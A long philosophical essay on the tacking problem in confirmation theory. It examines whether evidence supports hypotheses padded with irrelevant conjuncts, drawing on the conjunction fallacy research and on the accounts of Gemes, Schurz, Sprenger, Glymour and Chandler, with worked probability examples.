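A larger body of research concerns the conjunction fallacy, the error of rating a conjunction as more probable than one of its parts. In Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's best-known example (1983), Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a philosophy student, she was deeply concerned with social justice. Most people rank "Linda is a bank teller and a feminist" as more likely than "Linda is a bank teller".

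Crupi, Fitelson and Tentori suggested in 2008 that people who make this error are judging support, as in the roulette example. Suppose Linda's chance of being a bank teller is 0.05 with or without her description, but the description raises the chance that she is a feminist, if she is a teller, from 0.2 to 0.6. The probability that she is both rises from 0.01 to 0.03. The conjunction is still less probable than "bank teller", but the description supports only the conjunction. Crupi, Fitelson and Tentori stated three formal conditions under which the evidence confirms the conjunction more than the single claim, and the classic cases meet them.

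In Linda's case, the description supports the added claim but not the original one. The irrelevant conjunction problem is the reverse, since the comet supports only the original claim. So even if the explanation is right, it only predicts that people overrate a conjunction when the evidence supports the added claim. It does not predict what they will say when the added claim is irrelevant.

A study by Tentori, Crupi and Russo (2013) comes closer. *An evaluation of the role of inductive confirmation in relation to the conjunction fallacy* (Fisk, Marshall and colleagues, 2023) summarises one of its stories, in which a man has a degree in violin performance. The claim that he is an expert mountaineer is joined either to "gives music lessons" or to "owns an umbrella", which is very probable but has nothing to do with the violin. Participants committed the conjunction fallacy more often with the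 music lessons, so they evidently respond to whether the evidence supports the added claim, and not only to how probable that claim is. Still, the tacking problem needs an H that the evidence supports, and the umbrella version lacks one because a violin degree does not support expertise in mountaineering either.

*Is the conjunction fallacy tied to probabilistic confirmation?* (Schupbach 2012) reports three experiments on the 2008 account. In Experiment 1, the three conditions seemed to affect the fallacy, but people also tended to commit it in cases that did not meet them. In Experiments 2 and 3, people tended not to commit it in some cases that met all three conditions. Schupbach concluded that conditions of this type have at best a weak causal influence on the fallacy.

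Fisk and colleagues had 80 students and staff at an English university judge five stories, including Linda and the violinist. Between 33 and 44 per cent committed the fallacy, depending on the story. Participants also rated how strongly the evidence supported each claim. In the three stories that included background evidence, people who saw more support for the added claim thought it more probable, but they were not significantly more likely to commit the fallacy. A model based on the support ratings correctly identified only about 19 per cent of the fallacies. In the other two stories, where one claim supported the other, stronger support was associated with more fallacies in the fuller analysis, though the size of the effect varied between people.

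These results are less damaging to the 2013 study than they look. Tentori, Crupi and Russo changed the added claim, from music lessons to an umbrella. Fisk and colleagues kept each added claim fixed, always chose one with substantial support, and compared people who rated that support differently. An effect that shows up in the first design could be hard to detect in the second. Paperno, Marelli and colleagues also found evidence for the support account in a different kind of task. *Corpus-based estimates of word association predict biases in judgment of word co-occurrence likelihood* reports that, in three experimental settings, confirmation values affect how likely people think words are to occur together.

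*The conjunction fallacy* (Chung, Dorst, Mandelkern and a fourth author, 2025) raises a more serious difficulty for the 2013 study. An added claim that the evidence supports also tends to be relevant to the conversation. When the conversation is about a violinist, for example, music lessons are relevant and umbrellas are not. In two experiments, Chung and colleagues made the added claim relevant to the conversation without changing its probability or how well the evidence supported it. People then committed the fallacy more often, so relevance matters by itself.

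This finding suggests that people may reject the bundle because green cheese is off topic in a discussion of comets, rather than because of any judgement about evidence. That explanation would suit Maher, since a claim can be odd to say and still be true. But the finding concerns probability ratings, and judgements of support may work differently.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments tested the irrelevant-conjunct intuition. Participants in the urn study judged support, but not for conjunctions. In the fallacy studies, participants judged how probable conjunctions were, and Fisk and colleagues asked about support only for single claims. So the debate's starting premise, that most people think the evidence gives the bundle no support, rests on philosophers' reports of their own reactions and of how they think other people react.

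A direct test would be easy to design. Participants could read about the positive infection test and then say whether the result supports the claim "infected, with blood group O" and whether that claim is now more likely than before. Anyone who answered no to both questions would be wrong about the second, as the count of patients shows, and Maher would be right that the intuition is a mistake. Anyone who said that the claim is more likely but that the result does not support it would have made no error in probability, and researchers could then ask what they mean by "support". Another version could mention blood groups earlier in the story, so that group O was no longer off topic, and check whether the answers changed.

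## Must evidence support every part of a hypothesis?

Someone could accept that a positive test makes the claim "the patient is infected and has blood group O" more likely, yet deny that the test supports it. These views are consistent only if support requires more than a rise in probability. The best-developed proposal is that evidence must support every part of a claim to support the whole.

The case for requiring evidence to support every part of a hypothesis is strongest when the hypothesis contains the evidence itself, as with green grass and the doctrine of the Jehovah's Witnesses. In another of Schurz's examples, "I feel good" confirms "I feel good and you feel bad". If the two claims are independent and each has a probability of 0.5, learning that I feel good raises the probability of the conjunction from 0.25 to 0.5, but the probability that you feel bad stays at 0.5.

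In *Carnap-Confirmation, Content-Cutting, & Real Confirmation*, Gemes calls this "content-cutting", a diagnosis that Earman took up in 1992. Evidence cuts the content of a hypothesis when it entails part of that content, leaving less to check. For example, someone who learns that Ken is in Sydney only has to find out about the moon to settle whether "Ken is in Sydney and the moon is blue" is true, but has learned nothing about the moon itself. Gemes reserves the term "real confirmation" for evidence that raises the probability of a hypothesis and of every part of its content.

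This changes the treatment of Goodman's emeralds. With the earlier figures, seeing only green emeralds doubled the probability of "all emeralds are green" and of its rival, "observed emeralds are green and the rest are blue". To see what happens to the untested half of each hypothesis, suppose also that if the observed emeralds had not all been green, there would have been a 2 per cent chance that the rest were all green and a 10 per cent chance that they were all blue.

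| Claim | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All emeralds are green | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Unobserved emeralds are green | 0.41 | 0.8 |
| Observed emeralds are green, the rest blue | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Unobserved emeralds are blue | 0.051 | 0.002 |

The evidence raises the probability of the untested half of the green hypothesis and lowers that of the untested half of its rival. Comparing the whole hypotheses could not show this difference, because both doubled in probability.

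The two extra numbers are based on the assumption that unobserved emeralds tend to resemble observed ones. Gemes acknowledges this and does not claim to have solved David Hume's problem of why we may reason from the observed to the unobserved. A sceptic could choose numbers on which the evidence doesn't change the probability of either untested half, without breaking the rules of probability. Gemes argues only that we can accept that green emeralds raise the probability of the rival hypothesis without treating them as a reason to expect blue ones.

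### What counts as a part?

If every logical consequence of H counted as a part of H, Gemes's demand would be almost impossible to meet. Gemes proves that evidence can raise the probability of every consequence of H only by making H certain. The obstacle is the consequence "H or not-E". It follows from H, but it would also be true if E were false, and learning E rules out that possibility. In the infection example, "infected, or the test is negative" is true of 850 patients in 1,000. Among patients who test positive, it is true only of the infected, so a positive result lowers its probability from 0.85 to 0.75.

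Popper and Miller (1983), in *A proof of the impossibility of inductive probability*, built a sweeping argument on this consequence. Any hypothesis H is equivalent to the conjunction of "H or E" and "H or not-E", and on the difference measure d the changes in the two halves add up to the change in H:

change in H = change in "H or E" + change in "H or not-E"

For a positive infection test, the sum is 0.25 = 0.35 − 0.10. The first half follows from E, so its gain seems purely deductive. The second half seems to be the part of H that goes beyond E, and its probability falls by P(not-H|E) × P(not-E), here 0.25 × 0.4. That product is never negative, so evidence never supports the second half. Popper and Miller concluded that probabilities never provide inductive support. Their method, applied to a die, gives the awkward division of "it is 6" into "it is even" and "it is either 6 or odd".

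Some replies accept the division but question the word "deductive". *On the alleged impossibility of inductive probability* (1988) distinguishes purely deductive support from support for a claim that the evidence happens to entail. Intellectual Mathematics' *The Popper-Miller argument against probabilistic induction* adds Townsend's objection that if the gain in "H or E" were deductive support for H, almost any evidence would deductively support any hypothesis, even one it contradicts. Suppose a test never misses an infection but sometimes gives false positives. A negative result refutes "infected" but raises the probability of "infected, or the test is negative" to certainty.

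The other reply is that "H or not-E" is not a part of H. One argument for Popper and Miller's division is that "H or not-E" and E share no consequences except logical truths, whereas "infected" and "the test is positive" share the consequence "infected, or the test is positive". But Gemes denies that a shared consequence of this kind is shared content. If it were, Newton's laws would share content with almost any crackpot theory, because both entail "Newton's laws are true or the crackpot theory is".

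Schippers and Schurz turn this thought into a procedure. For hypotheses built from simple sentences with "and", "or" and "not", it works as follows:

1. List every statement that follows from the hypothesis and consists of simple sentences, or their denials, joined by "or". A single sentence or denial also qualifies.
2. Cross out any statement that follows from a stronger one on the list.
3. The statements left are the content elements. A content part is one element or a conjunction of several.

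For the bundle "infected, with blood group O", the list of consequences includes "infected", "group O", "infected or not group O" and "infected, or the moon is round". The last two follow from "infected", so we drop them. This leaves "infected" (H) and "group O" (X) as the elements, and the parts are H, X and H∧X. "Infected, or the test is negative" is likewise not a part of "infected", because any other sentence could replace the words after "or" and the result would still follow from "infected".

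The elements together are equivalent to the original hypothesis, so the procedure loses no information. Logically equivalent wordings have the same elements, so rewriting "infected and group O" as "it is false that the patient is either uninfected or not group O" does not make the bundle indivisible. Researchers in computational logic call these elements "prime implicates". For statements about "all" or "some", Schippers and Schurz use a more general rule, under which an element cannot be equivalent to a conjunction of shorter sentences.

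### Full, partial and averaged support

Genuine confirmation, Schurz's version of the idea, looks only at parts that go beyond the evidence, meaning parts that E does not entail. Schippers and Schurz also leave out parts that entail E, so that "E and X" cannot earn credit as a part of itself. They then define three notions:

- **Full:** E raises the probability of every remaining part.
- **Partial:** E raises the probability of at least one remaining part and lowers none. (In the 2017 paper this is sufficient for partial confirmation, and the first half of it is necessary.)
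- **Quantitative:** the score is the average of E's support for the remaining parts, on whichever confirmation measure one prefers.

Three of the earlier cases show how bundles differ under these notions. The first three columns of figures give the change in probability, which is the score on d.

| Added claim | H | X | H∧X | Average | Genuine confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group O, unconnected with the test | 0.25 | 0 | 0.10 | about 0.117 | partial |
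| Group O, all false positives in group O | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 | about 0.167 | full |
| Vaccinated | 0.25 | −0.10 | 0.05 | about 0.067 | mixed |

The first two bundles have the same prior and posterior, but checking their parts distinguishes them. In the third row, the test raises the probability of one part and lowers that of another. Schippers and Schurz leave such cases undecided between their two conditions for partial confirmation, because a rule that ignores the sizes of these changes can't determine whether the gains outweigh the losses.

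Averaging also reduces the dependence on a choice of measure, which was a problem for the weaker-support reply. On the ratio measure r, infection (H) and the bundle (H∧X) both score 1.5. Subtracting 1, so that irrelevant evidence scores 0, gives 0.5 for H, 0 for X and 0.5 for H∧X. The average is about 0.33, compared with 0.5 for infection alone. Schippers and Schurz prove that an irrelevant addition lowers the averaged score on all eleven measures they consider. This is because X scores 0 and the bundle scores no more than H on any of these measures, so the average is at most two-thirds of H's score.

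Pitts, who thinks an irrelevant claim should make no difference to the score, would not count this as progress. r also has a problem for people who do want the score to fall, because adding further irrelevant claims hardly lowers it. With a second irrelevant claim, four of the seven parts include H and score 0.5 each, so the average is about 0.29. However many irrelevant claims one adds, slightly more than half the parts include H, so the average stays above 0.25. A hypothesis about gravity joined to a hundred unrelated claims would keep over half the score it has alone.

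Averaging also lets Dr. Cheap's trick of padding a hypothesis that has failed a test work again. Crupi and Tentori recommended the Z measure because it blocks this trick. After a negative infection test, Z gives −0.75 to both infection and the bundle. The averaged Z score is −0.75 for infection but only −0.5 for the bundle, because blood group again contributes zero. Schippers and Schurz set this dispute aside, remarking that it is also plausible for irrelevant claims to weaken both confirmation and disconfirmation. Anyone who shares Dr. Hardwork's view will have to apply the test part by part, without averaging.

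The rule that removes parts entailing E causes a different problem. Without the rule, "I feel good and you feel bad" would average 0.125 on d, although the evidence has no bearing on how you feel. But "all emeralds are green" does not split into shorter sentences, so it is its only element, and it entails "if this stone is an emerald, it is green". If that is the evidence, the rule removes the law's only part, and the law scores zero by default. If the evidence is described more fully, as "this stone is a green emerald", the law no longer entails it and can score again. A better rule might remove a part only when E is one of the elements it is built from.

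### Which parts does a successful prediction support?

Probability theory does not determine how a gain in a hypothesis's probability spreads to its parts, so Schurz proposes conditions for it. Lehtinen's *Inferential Rules for Confirmatory Robustness* uses one of them to help explain what scientists learn when a model's result agrees with observation. Under this condition, the gain spreads to a part only if the hypothesis needs that part to make the evidence as probable as it does. For example, if a modeller adds "the moon is made of green cheese" to the assumptions of an economic model, every result still follows. But the results followed without that assumption, so their agreement with observation does not support it.

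This condition is sensible as a rule about derivations but too strict as a rule about probabilities. Take the coin that lands heads nine times in ten, with a fair coin as the alternative, and let X be heads on the second toss. The bias hypothesis, H, makes heads on the first toss just as probable without X as with it, so the condition implies that X gains no support. Yet when the first toss lands heads, the probability of X rises from 0.70 to about 0.76. Evidence can support X through X's connection with H, even though X adds nothing to the prediction. Lehtinen replies that a counterexample must use probabilities that it would be rational to have, but the probabilities in this example clearly meet that requirement.

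A second condition concerns hypotheses fitted to the evidence after the fact. Schurz's example is an economic recession, explained by "God wants a recession, and whatever God wants happens". This entails the recession, so the recession raises its probability. But replacing "a recession" with "a boom" would have explained a boom equally well, so the general framework, "there is something God wants, and whatever God wants happens", gains no support. Schurz's later definition excludes such cases even from partial confirmation by requiring E to fully support some part of the hypothesis, along with everything that part contains. "God wants a recession" fails because it contains "God wants something", which the recession doesn't support.

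A successful prediction that played no role in the fitting could still support the fitted hypothesis. In cross-validation, statisticians similarly fit a curve to one portion of their data and test it on another. A curve with enough adjustable terms can pass through any set of points, so a good fit to the first portion alone is little evidence that a curve of that kind is right.

### A limit that more testing cannot raise

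Schurz's most persuasive reason for examining the parts of a hypothesis doesn't require a new definition of confirmation. A conjunction is never more probable than either of its conjuncts, so if a series of results never raises the probability of X, it can't make a bundle containing X more probable than X was at the start.

Suppose the patient takes the infection test repeatedly. The results are independent of one another given infection and given no infection, and blood group makes no difference to them. Each positive result then triples the odds of infection.

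| Positive results | Infection | Infection and blood group O |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.39 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.40 |

Each positive test raises the bundle's probability, so on the usual definition each one confirms it. But by the product identity, that probability stays below P(X|H), here 0.4, even after a thousand positives. When X is connected with H, this limit can differ from the prior probability of X. For "infected and vaccinated", the limit is 0.2, half the prior probability that the patient is vaccinated. For the biased coin, with X as heads on some later toss, the limit is 0.9, above the prior of 0.7.

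This can seem to conflict with a standard theorem, on which accumulating evidence drives a hypothesis towards certainty. The theorem has three conditions:

- each result is more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, by at least some fixed margin;
- the results are independent of one another if the hypothesis is true;
- the results are independent of one another if the hypothesis is false.

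The bundle meets the first condition, because a positive result has a probability of 0.9 if the bundle is true and 0.525 if it is false. It also meets the second but fails the third, as the patient counts show. Of the 800 patients who do not fit the bundle, 420 test positive the first time. Of these, 270 are infected patients with other blood groups, who are likely to test positive again. On average, 288 of the 420 test positive again, or about 69 per cent, compared with 52.5 per cent the first time.

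The first positive result multiplies the odds of the bundle by about 1.71. Someone who used the same factor for each later result would wrongly put the bundle's probability at 0.42 after two positive results and 0.56 after three, both above the true limit of 0.40.

If a claim covers several possibilities and the results are independent within each, Schurz proves that independence fails in this way whenever the possibilities give the results different probabilities. Denials of bundles are especially prone to this, because a bundle can be false in many ways. To apply the theorem safely to a hypothesis with several elements, one has to check independence within every combination of true and false elements, which means four combinations for two elements and 1,024 for ten.

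It follows that evidence can make a hypothesis certain only if, taken together, it supports every part that was not already certain. Full genuine confirmation by a single result does not guarantee this. In the case where all false positives have group O, one positive test raises the probability of group O from 0.4 to 0.55. This increase comes from the possibility that the patient is uninfected, which becomes less likely with each further positive. The probability of group O therefore falls to about 0.53 after two positives and eventually returns to 0.4, so the bundle never becomes certain even though the first result supported every part of it.

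### Does the answer depend on vocabulary?

Logically equivalent wordings of a hypothesis have the same content elements within one vocabulary, but changing which sentences count as simple can change those elements. If blood group is unconnected with infection and with the test, a positive result gives only partial genuine confirmation to the bundle "infected, with a blood group other than O", because the probability of a blood group other than O is 0.6 both before and after the result.

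Now suppose that a hospital never records blood groups but records whether patients are "matched", meaning either infected and not in group O, or uninfected and in group O. In this vocabulary, the same bundle is "infected and matched", and its elements are "infected" and "matched".

| Part | Before | After a positive test |
|---|---|---|
| Infected | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Matched | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Infected and matched | 0.30 | 0.45 |

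The evidence now supports every part of the bundle, so the bundle gets full genuine confirmation, even though nothing about the patient, the test or the probabilities has changed. "Another blood group" no longer counts as a part, because the new vocabulary can express it only as "infected if and only if matched".

One could reply that "matched" is an artificial category and blood group is a real one. Schippers and Schurz say that their account needs only some natural way of dividing hypotheses, and that others may improve on theirs. Gemes likewise warns against hoping for a purely formal theory of real confirmation. This is reasonable, and everyone already has to prefer some categories to others because of Goodman's puzzle. But we must then judge which categories are natural before we can apply the definition, and we cannot use the definition to decide.

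Even when they use the same vocabulary, philosophers disagree about what counts as a part of a hypothesis. Krämer (2016), in *A hyperintensional criterion of irrelevance*, tests Gemes's definition on two fair coins, A and B. The hypothesis is "A landed heads or B landed tails, and A landed tails or B landed heads", which is true exactly when the coins land the same way. Learning that A landed heads leaves the probability of the hypothesis at 1/2 but raises that of the first conjunct from 3/4 to 1. On Gemes's definition, neither conjunct is a part of the hypothesis, so the result for A is irrelevant to it. That is hard to accept, since finding out whether the coins match requires looking at both. Schippers and Schurz's procedure avoids this problem by counting both conjuncts as elements.

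Krämer attributes the difficulty to the principle that logically equivalent sentences have the same parts. If Q follows from P, then P is equivalent to "P and Q". So if a conjunction always had its conjuncts as parts, every consequence of P would be a part of P, including "P or not-E". Krämer rejects the principle and adopts an account by Kit Fine, in which a sentence's content depends on the particular states of affairs that make it true. "Infected" can then differ in content from "infected, and infected or negative". A drawback is that rewording a hypothesis can change its parts, which Schippers and Schurz set out to prevent.

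The limit on repeated testing holds however one divides the claim, because a claim is never more probable than its consequences. In the hospital's vocabulary, a positive test raises the probability of every part of "infected and matched", but no number of positive tests can raise the probability of the bundle above 0.6.

### Maher's objection

Maher says that evidence need not support every part of a hypothesis to confirm it, and that supporting every part is not enough to confirm the whole. Whether he is right depends on what "confirm" means and what counts as a part.

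If "confirm" means "raise the probability of", evidence can confirm a hypothesis without supporting every part of it, as the blood-group bundle shows. On Gemes's account, supporting every part is sufficient for confirmation, because a hypothesis counts as one of its own parts. It would not be sufficient if only the separate conjuncts counted. In Koscholke's card example, learning that a card is red supports "heart" and supports "diamond", but the card cannot be both. Schurz therefore requires support for conjunctions of elements as well.

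Maher's remark was about ordinary usage, where he thinks a confirmed claim must also be highly probable. In that sense, support for every part is not enough for confirmation. Gemes gives an example with two dice. The hypothesis is that the first die shows an even number and the second an odd one, and the evidence is that the first shows 6 and the second shows 1, 3 or 6. The evidence raises the probability of "first even" from 1/2 to 1, of "second odd" from 1/2 to 2/3, and of the conjunction from 1/4 to 2/3. Every part becomes more probable, but few people would call a claim confirmed when it has a one-in-three chance of being false.

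Scientific practice also suggests that support for every part is not necessary. Gemes discusses experiments connected with Bell's theorem, which concerns correlations between distant particles. Physicists generally take these experiments to confirm quantum mechanics, but not to support the Schrödinger equation, which describes how quantum systems change over time. If confirming a theory required support for every part, hardly any experiment would confirm a broad theory. Gemes answers that we should ask which parts of such a theory an experiment confirms. That is good advice, but it gives up the claim that scientists mean support for every part when they say an experiment "confirms the theory".

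Sometimes, though, it matters whether the whole hypothesis is true. In another of Gemes's examples, June's daughters Laura and Sophie have taken the bar exam, and June's secretary remembers only that either Laura passed or Sophie failed. Suppose each daughter had an even chance of passing, independently of the other. The news raises the probability that both passed from 1/4 to 1/3, and June is relieved. Gemes thinks she has made a mistake, because the news lowers Sophie's chance of having passed from 1/2 to 1/3. If June wants to know how each daughter did, Gemes is right. But if she has bet money that both passed, the news makes her bet worth more.

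## Do rival accounts of evidence avoid the problem?

Gemes and Schurz ask more of evidence than a rise in probability, but they still start from the probabilities of hypotheses, which some philosophers would rather do without. Sprenger (2011), in *Hypothetico-Deductive Confirmation*, points out that scientists often agree on how strong an argument for a theory is while disagreeing about how plausible the theory is. In Sprenger's view, a Bayesian calculation measures the effect of evidence on belief but leaves out the relation between theory and evidence that produces the effect. An account of that relation might rule out support for the bundle from the start, so there would be no support to measure or explain away.

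### Stricter rules for successful predictions

On the simple hypothetico-deductive account, evidence that confirms a claim also confirms any bundle containing it, because a valid argument stays valid when a premise is added. Sprenger's example is Thomas Young's double-slit experiment, in which light passes through two slits and forms bright and dark bands on a screen, as waves would. On this account, the bands confirm "light is an electromagnetic wave and the Earth is a disc".

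In 1991 Schurz proposed keeping the requirement that a hypothesis entail the prediction that confirms it. He added that neither the premises nor the conclusion may contain anything we could replace without breaking the entailment. The claim about the Earth fails this test because the hypothesis still entails the bands if we replace "is a disc" with "is a cube". The bands therefore confirm the claim about light but not the bundle.

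The rule is sensitive to wording. "Everyone on the ward is infected" entails "Ann is infected", and replacing "infected" in that conclusion with an arbitrary word would break the entailment. But "Ann is infected or Ann is infected" means the same thing, and there we could replace the second "infected" with any other word and the entailment would still hold. Sprenger objects that confirmation should not depend on how someone phrases an observation report, and finds that Schurz's later repairs make the account less elegant and harder to follow.

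The rule can also exclude good evidence. Suppose we know that infected people run a fever, and we test "everyone on the ward is infected" by taking the temperature of Ann, who is on the ward. A fever should support the hypothesis. But "infected" only links the premises and doesn't appear in the conclusion that Ann has a fever. If we replace it with "poisoned" in both premises, they still entail that conclusion, so "infected" counts as idle under the rule. Sprenger reports this type of case as one of Gemes's objections.

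Gemes starts from content parts and requires the evidence to be a real part of the combined content of the hypothesis and the background knowledge. This requirement doesn't exclude the bundle, because "Ann is infected" is also a real part of "everyone on the ward is infected and has blood group O". Gemes therefore adds a rule about axioms, the basic claims from which the rest of a theory follows. Evidence confirms an axiom only if the axiom yields the evidence and no natural subset of the theory's axioms yields the evidence without including that axiom. Under this rule, the comet confirms the axiom about gravity but not Coulomb's law.

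This gives the right answer if we list the two laws separately. If we treated "Newton's theory and Coulomb's law" as a single axiom, the prediction would depend on that axiom, and the comet would confirm all of it, including Coulomb's law. The account therefore has to say which lists of axioms are "natural". Sprenger complains that this is unclear, and adds that we may want to test a hypothesis that is not an axiom of any theory.

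In his own repair, Sprenger avoids axioms by asking what would have followed if the prediction had failed. Suppose the bundle is "everyone on the ward is infected and has blood group O", and the laboratory reports that Ann is infected.

1. Apply the bundle to the person the evidence is about. It implies that Ann is infected and has group O.
2. Suppose the prediction had failed, so that Ann was not infected. It would follow that the bundle was false of Ann, which means that Ann was not infected or did not have group O.
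3. Check whether that conclusion is a content part of "Ann is not infected". It is not, because "or did not have group O" is padding.

The report therefore does not confirm the bundle. It does confirm "everyone on the ward is infected", because there the second step adds nothing irrelevant. A report that Ann is infected and has blood group O would confirm the bundle. The procedure turns an irrelevant conjunct into an irrelevant disjunct, which the definition of content parts already excludes.

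Sprenger presents this as a compromise between two traditions in *A Synthesis of Hempelian and Hypothetico-Deductive Confirmation* (2013). The hypothesis must predict the evidence, and the evidence must be an instance of the hypothesis, as Hempel wanted. The second requirement is too strict as it stands. For example, a biologist may be able to use each cell for only one experiment. If one cell turns out to have property F and another to have property G, neither result is an instance of "all these cells have F and G", even when the two are taken together.

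To allow for this, Sprenger lets evidence confirm a theory piece by piece. We split the theory into content parts that together entail it, and the evidence must include an instance of each part. Sprenger's example is the theory that only Plasmodium parasites cause malaria. Researchers could run a separate trial on patients with each type of malaria, and if every trial succeeded, the results would confirm the whole theory. In the ward example, the findings that Ann is infected and that Ben has group O would together confirm the bundle.

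This account excludes some ordinary evidence. The fact that Ann has shaken hands with Ben does not confirm "everyone on the ward has shaken everyone's hand", because a full instance would have to cover every pairing of the two, including each with themselves. The account also cannot confirm hypotheses that are true only if infinitely many things exist, and it has difficulty with claims that something exists. Sprenger accepts these limitations, agreeing with Gemes that an account of confirmation should err on the side of excluding too much.

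Glymour argued that the whole approach is hopeless, partly because of a problem with background knowledge. Suppose we know that the comet returned. Then we also know that if the moon is made of cheese, the comet returned, since an "if" statement of this kind is true whenever its second half is. If we add that statement to the background knowledge, the cheese hypothesis entails the comet's return and so gains support from it. Gemes made the rule about axioms slightly stricter to block this argument. Sprenger thinks that is unnecessary, because we know the "if" statement only from having seen the comet, so the argument counts the evidence twice. That seems right, and it leaves irrelevant additions as the main difficulty.

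### Irrelevant additions to the evidence

People can also add an irrelevant claim to the evidence. If Newton's theory entails that the comet will return, it also entails the weaker statement "the comet will return or the Eiffel Tower is 324 metres high". Someone who measures the tower and finds that it is 324 metres high learns that this statement is true. On the simple account, that measurement confirms Newton's theory.

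Schurz's and Gemes's rules both exclude this, since the part about the tower is idle. Moretti (2006), in *The Tacking by Disjunction Paradox*, questions whether solutions of this type, including Gemes's, address the source of the difficulty. Moretti argues that Bayesians can avoid the problem more simply by insisting that people update on everything they have learned.

In the earlier comet example, Newton's theory had a prior of 0.3 and the comet's return a prior of 0.4. Suppose the claim about the tower has a probability of 0.5 and is unrelated to either.

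| What someone learns | Probability of Newton's theory |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.30 |
| The tower is 324 metres high | 0.30 |
| The comet returned or the tower is 324 metres high, but not which | about 0.43 |
| The comet returned | 0.75 |

The padded statement supports the theory for someone who knows only that statement, and this is reasonable, because they have some reason to think that the comet returned. The person with the tape measure knows more, and given all of that person's evidence, the theory is no more probable than before.

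Moretti argues that hypothetico-deductivists cannot use the same reply. One obstacle is that we nearly always observe more than a theory entails. Newton's theory did not entail that an amateur astronomer would be the first to see the comet, on Christmas night. If hypothetico-deductivists considered only the total evidence, which the theory does not entail, the comet's return would confirm nothing. They have to use a weaker statement of what people saw, but "the comet returned or the tower is 324 metres high" is also a weaker statement. They therefore need a rule about which ways of weakening the evidence are legitimate, and Schurz and Gemes were trying to supply one.

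Bayesians do not close this gap entirely. They can easily prove that a hypothesis becomes more probable when we learn only something it entails. Okasha and Thébault show in *Is there a Bayesian justification of hypothetico-deductive inference?* that the proof does not necessarily carry over when we learn something stronger. For example, the hypothesis that a card is a spade entails that it is black. If we look and see a club, the prediction has come true but the hypothesis is false.

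### Using one law to test another

In *Theory and Evidence* (1980), Glymour offers an alternative in which each piece of evidence bears on a single hypothesis within a theory. Many laws involve quantities that nobody has measured directly. Glymour proposes computing those quantities from the measurements, using other parts of the theory, and then checking whether they fit the law. This is called "bootstrapping" because the theory is used to help test itself.

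A simple electric circuit shows how it works. By one law, voltage equals current times resistance. By another, the heat given off each second equals resistance times the square of the current. The laboratory has no instrument for measuring current, but it measures a resistance of 2 ohms, a heat output of 18 watts and a voltage of 6 volts. From the heat law, the square of the current is 18 / 2 = 9, so the current is 3 amps. The voltage law then requires 3 × 2 = 6 volts, which matches the voltmeter. If the voltmeter had read 8 volts, the result would have contradicted the voltage law. The same readings also test the heat law if the current is calculated from the voltage law instead.

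We can now add the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. The two circuit laws don't let us compute anything about the moon from a voltmeter, so the readings test the laws but could not have counted for or against the new claim. If evidence supports a theory as a whole only when it supports every hypothesis in it, then the readings do not confirm the bundle.

Glymour originally allowed a hypothesis to be used in its own test. For example, we could measure the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, use the gas law to compute the law's unknown constant for that sample, and then take new measurements to see whether the law holds with that constant. Glymour gave this up after critics objected to letting evidence confirm a hypothesis relative to itself. *Bootstrap Confirmation Made Quantitative* notes that the practice later became known as "macho-bootstrapping". The restriction rules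 out the gas test, even though that test looks sensible.

Even with the restriction, two silly claims can be used to support each other. Suppose one claim is that the moon is made of cheese, and the other is that the moon is made of cheese if and only if this voltmeter reads 6 volts. If the voltmeter does read 6 volts, the reading together with either claim implies the other. A reading of 8 volts would have refuted either claim given the other, so each seems to have passed a test that it could have failed.

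A probabilistic version can exclude the pair. *Bootstrap confirmation made quantitative* (Douven and Meijs 2006) extends Glymour's all-or-nothing account to degrees of support. In probabilistic terms, evidence must raise the probability of each hypothesis given some other part of the theory, and it must not lower the probability of any hypothesis given any other part. Suppose a reading of 6 volts had a probability of 0.4 beforehand and the cheese claim one in a million. The link then starts with a probability of about 0.6, since it is true if the moon is not cheese and the voltmeter shows something else. After the reading, the link can be true only if the moon is cheese, so its probability falls to one in a million. If background knowledge alone may serve as the "other part", the reading counts against the link, and the theory fails the second requirement.

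The two clauses do not remove the dependence on vocabulary that troubled Gemes and Schurz, because bootstrapping excludes an irrelevant claim only if we first list it separately. At the hospital that records whether patients are "matched" instead of recording their blood groups, a positive test makes both "infected" and "matched" more probable. It also raises the probability of "infected" given "matched" from 0.6 to about 0.82, and leaves the probability of "matched" given "infected" at 0.6. The theory made up of these two claims meets both clauses. The equivalent theory made up of "infected" and "not group O" fails the first clause, because the test never changes the probability of a blood group.

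### Comparing hypotheses in pairs

Another approach compares how well evidence supports different hypotheses, rather than asking whether it supports one by itself. In 1965 the philosopher Ian Hacking stated what he called the law of likelihood: data are better evidence for one hypothesis than for another if they are more probable under the first. The ratio of the two probabilities measures how much better, and the comparison does not use prior probabilities. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo discusses the law in *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence* (2019).

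On this approach, we have to ask what the bundle is competing with. In the infection example, a positive test has a probability of 0.9 if the patient is infected and has group O. Its probability under four competitors is as follows.

| Competitor | P(positive test) | Ratio in favour of the bundle |
|---|---|---|
| Infected, other blood group | 0.9 | 1 |
| Not infected, group O | 0.3 | 3 |
| Not infected | 0.3 | 3 |
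| The bundle is false | 0.525 | about 1.71 |

The first row holds whenever X is conditionally irrelevant. P(E|H) is an average of P(E|H∧X) and P(E|H∧not-X), so if one of these equals the average, the other must too. The evidence therefore raises the probability of "H and X" and of "H and not-X" by the same factor. The comet supports Newton's theory with a cheese moon exactly as well as it does with a rocky one.

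Jake Chandler used this idea in *Solving the Tacking Problem with Contrast Classes* (2007). He argued that besides the usual relation between evidence and one hypothesis, there is a relation between evidence and two competing hypotheses. People who deny that the comet supports the cheese bundle are tacitly comparing the bundle with a competitor, and the evidence does not favour the bundle over that competitor. If the competitor is Newton's theory without the cheese, the denial is true, and it is compatible with the Bayesian theorem that the comet raises the bundle's probability.

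This explains why sensible people would deny that the evidence supports the bundle, which Maher's argument left open. It also shows what they get right. Mentioning cheese in a discussion of comets raises the question "why cheese and not rock?", and the comet gives no reason to prefer either.

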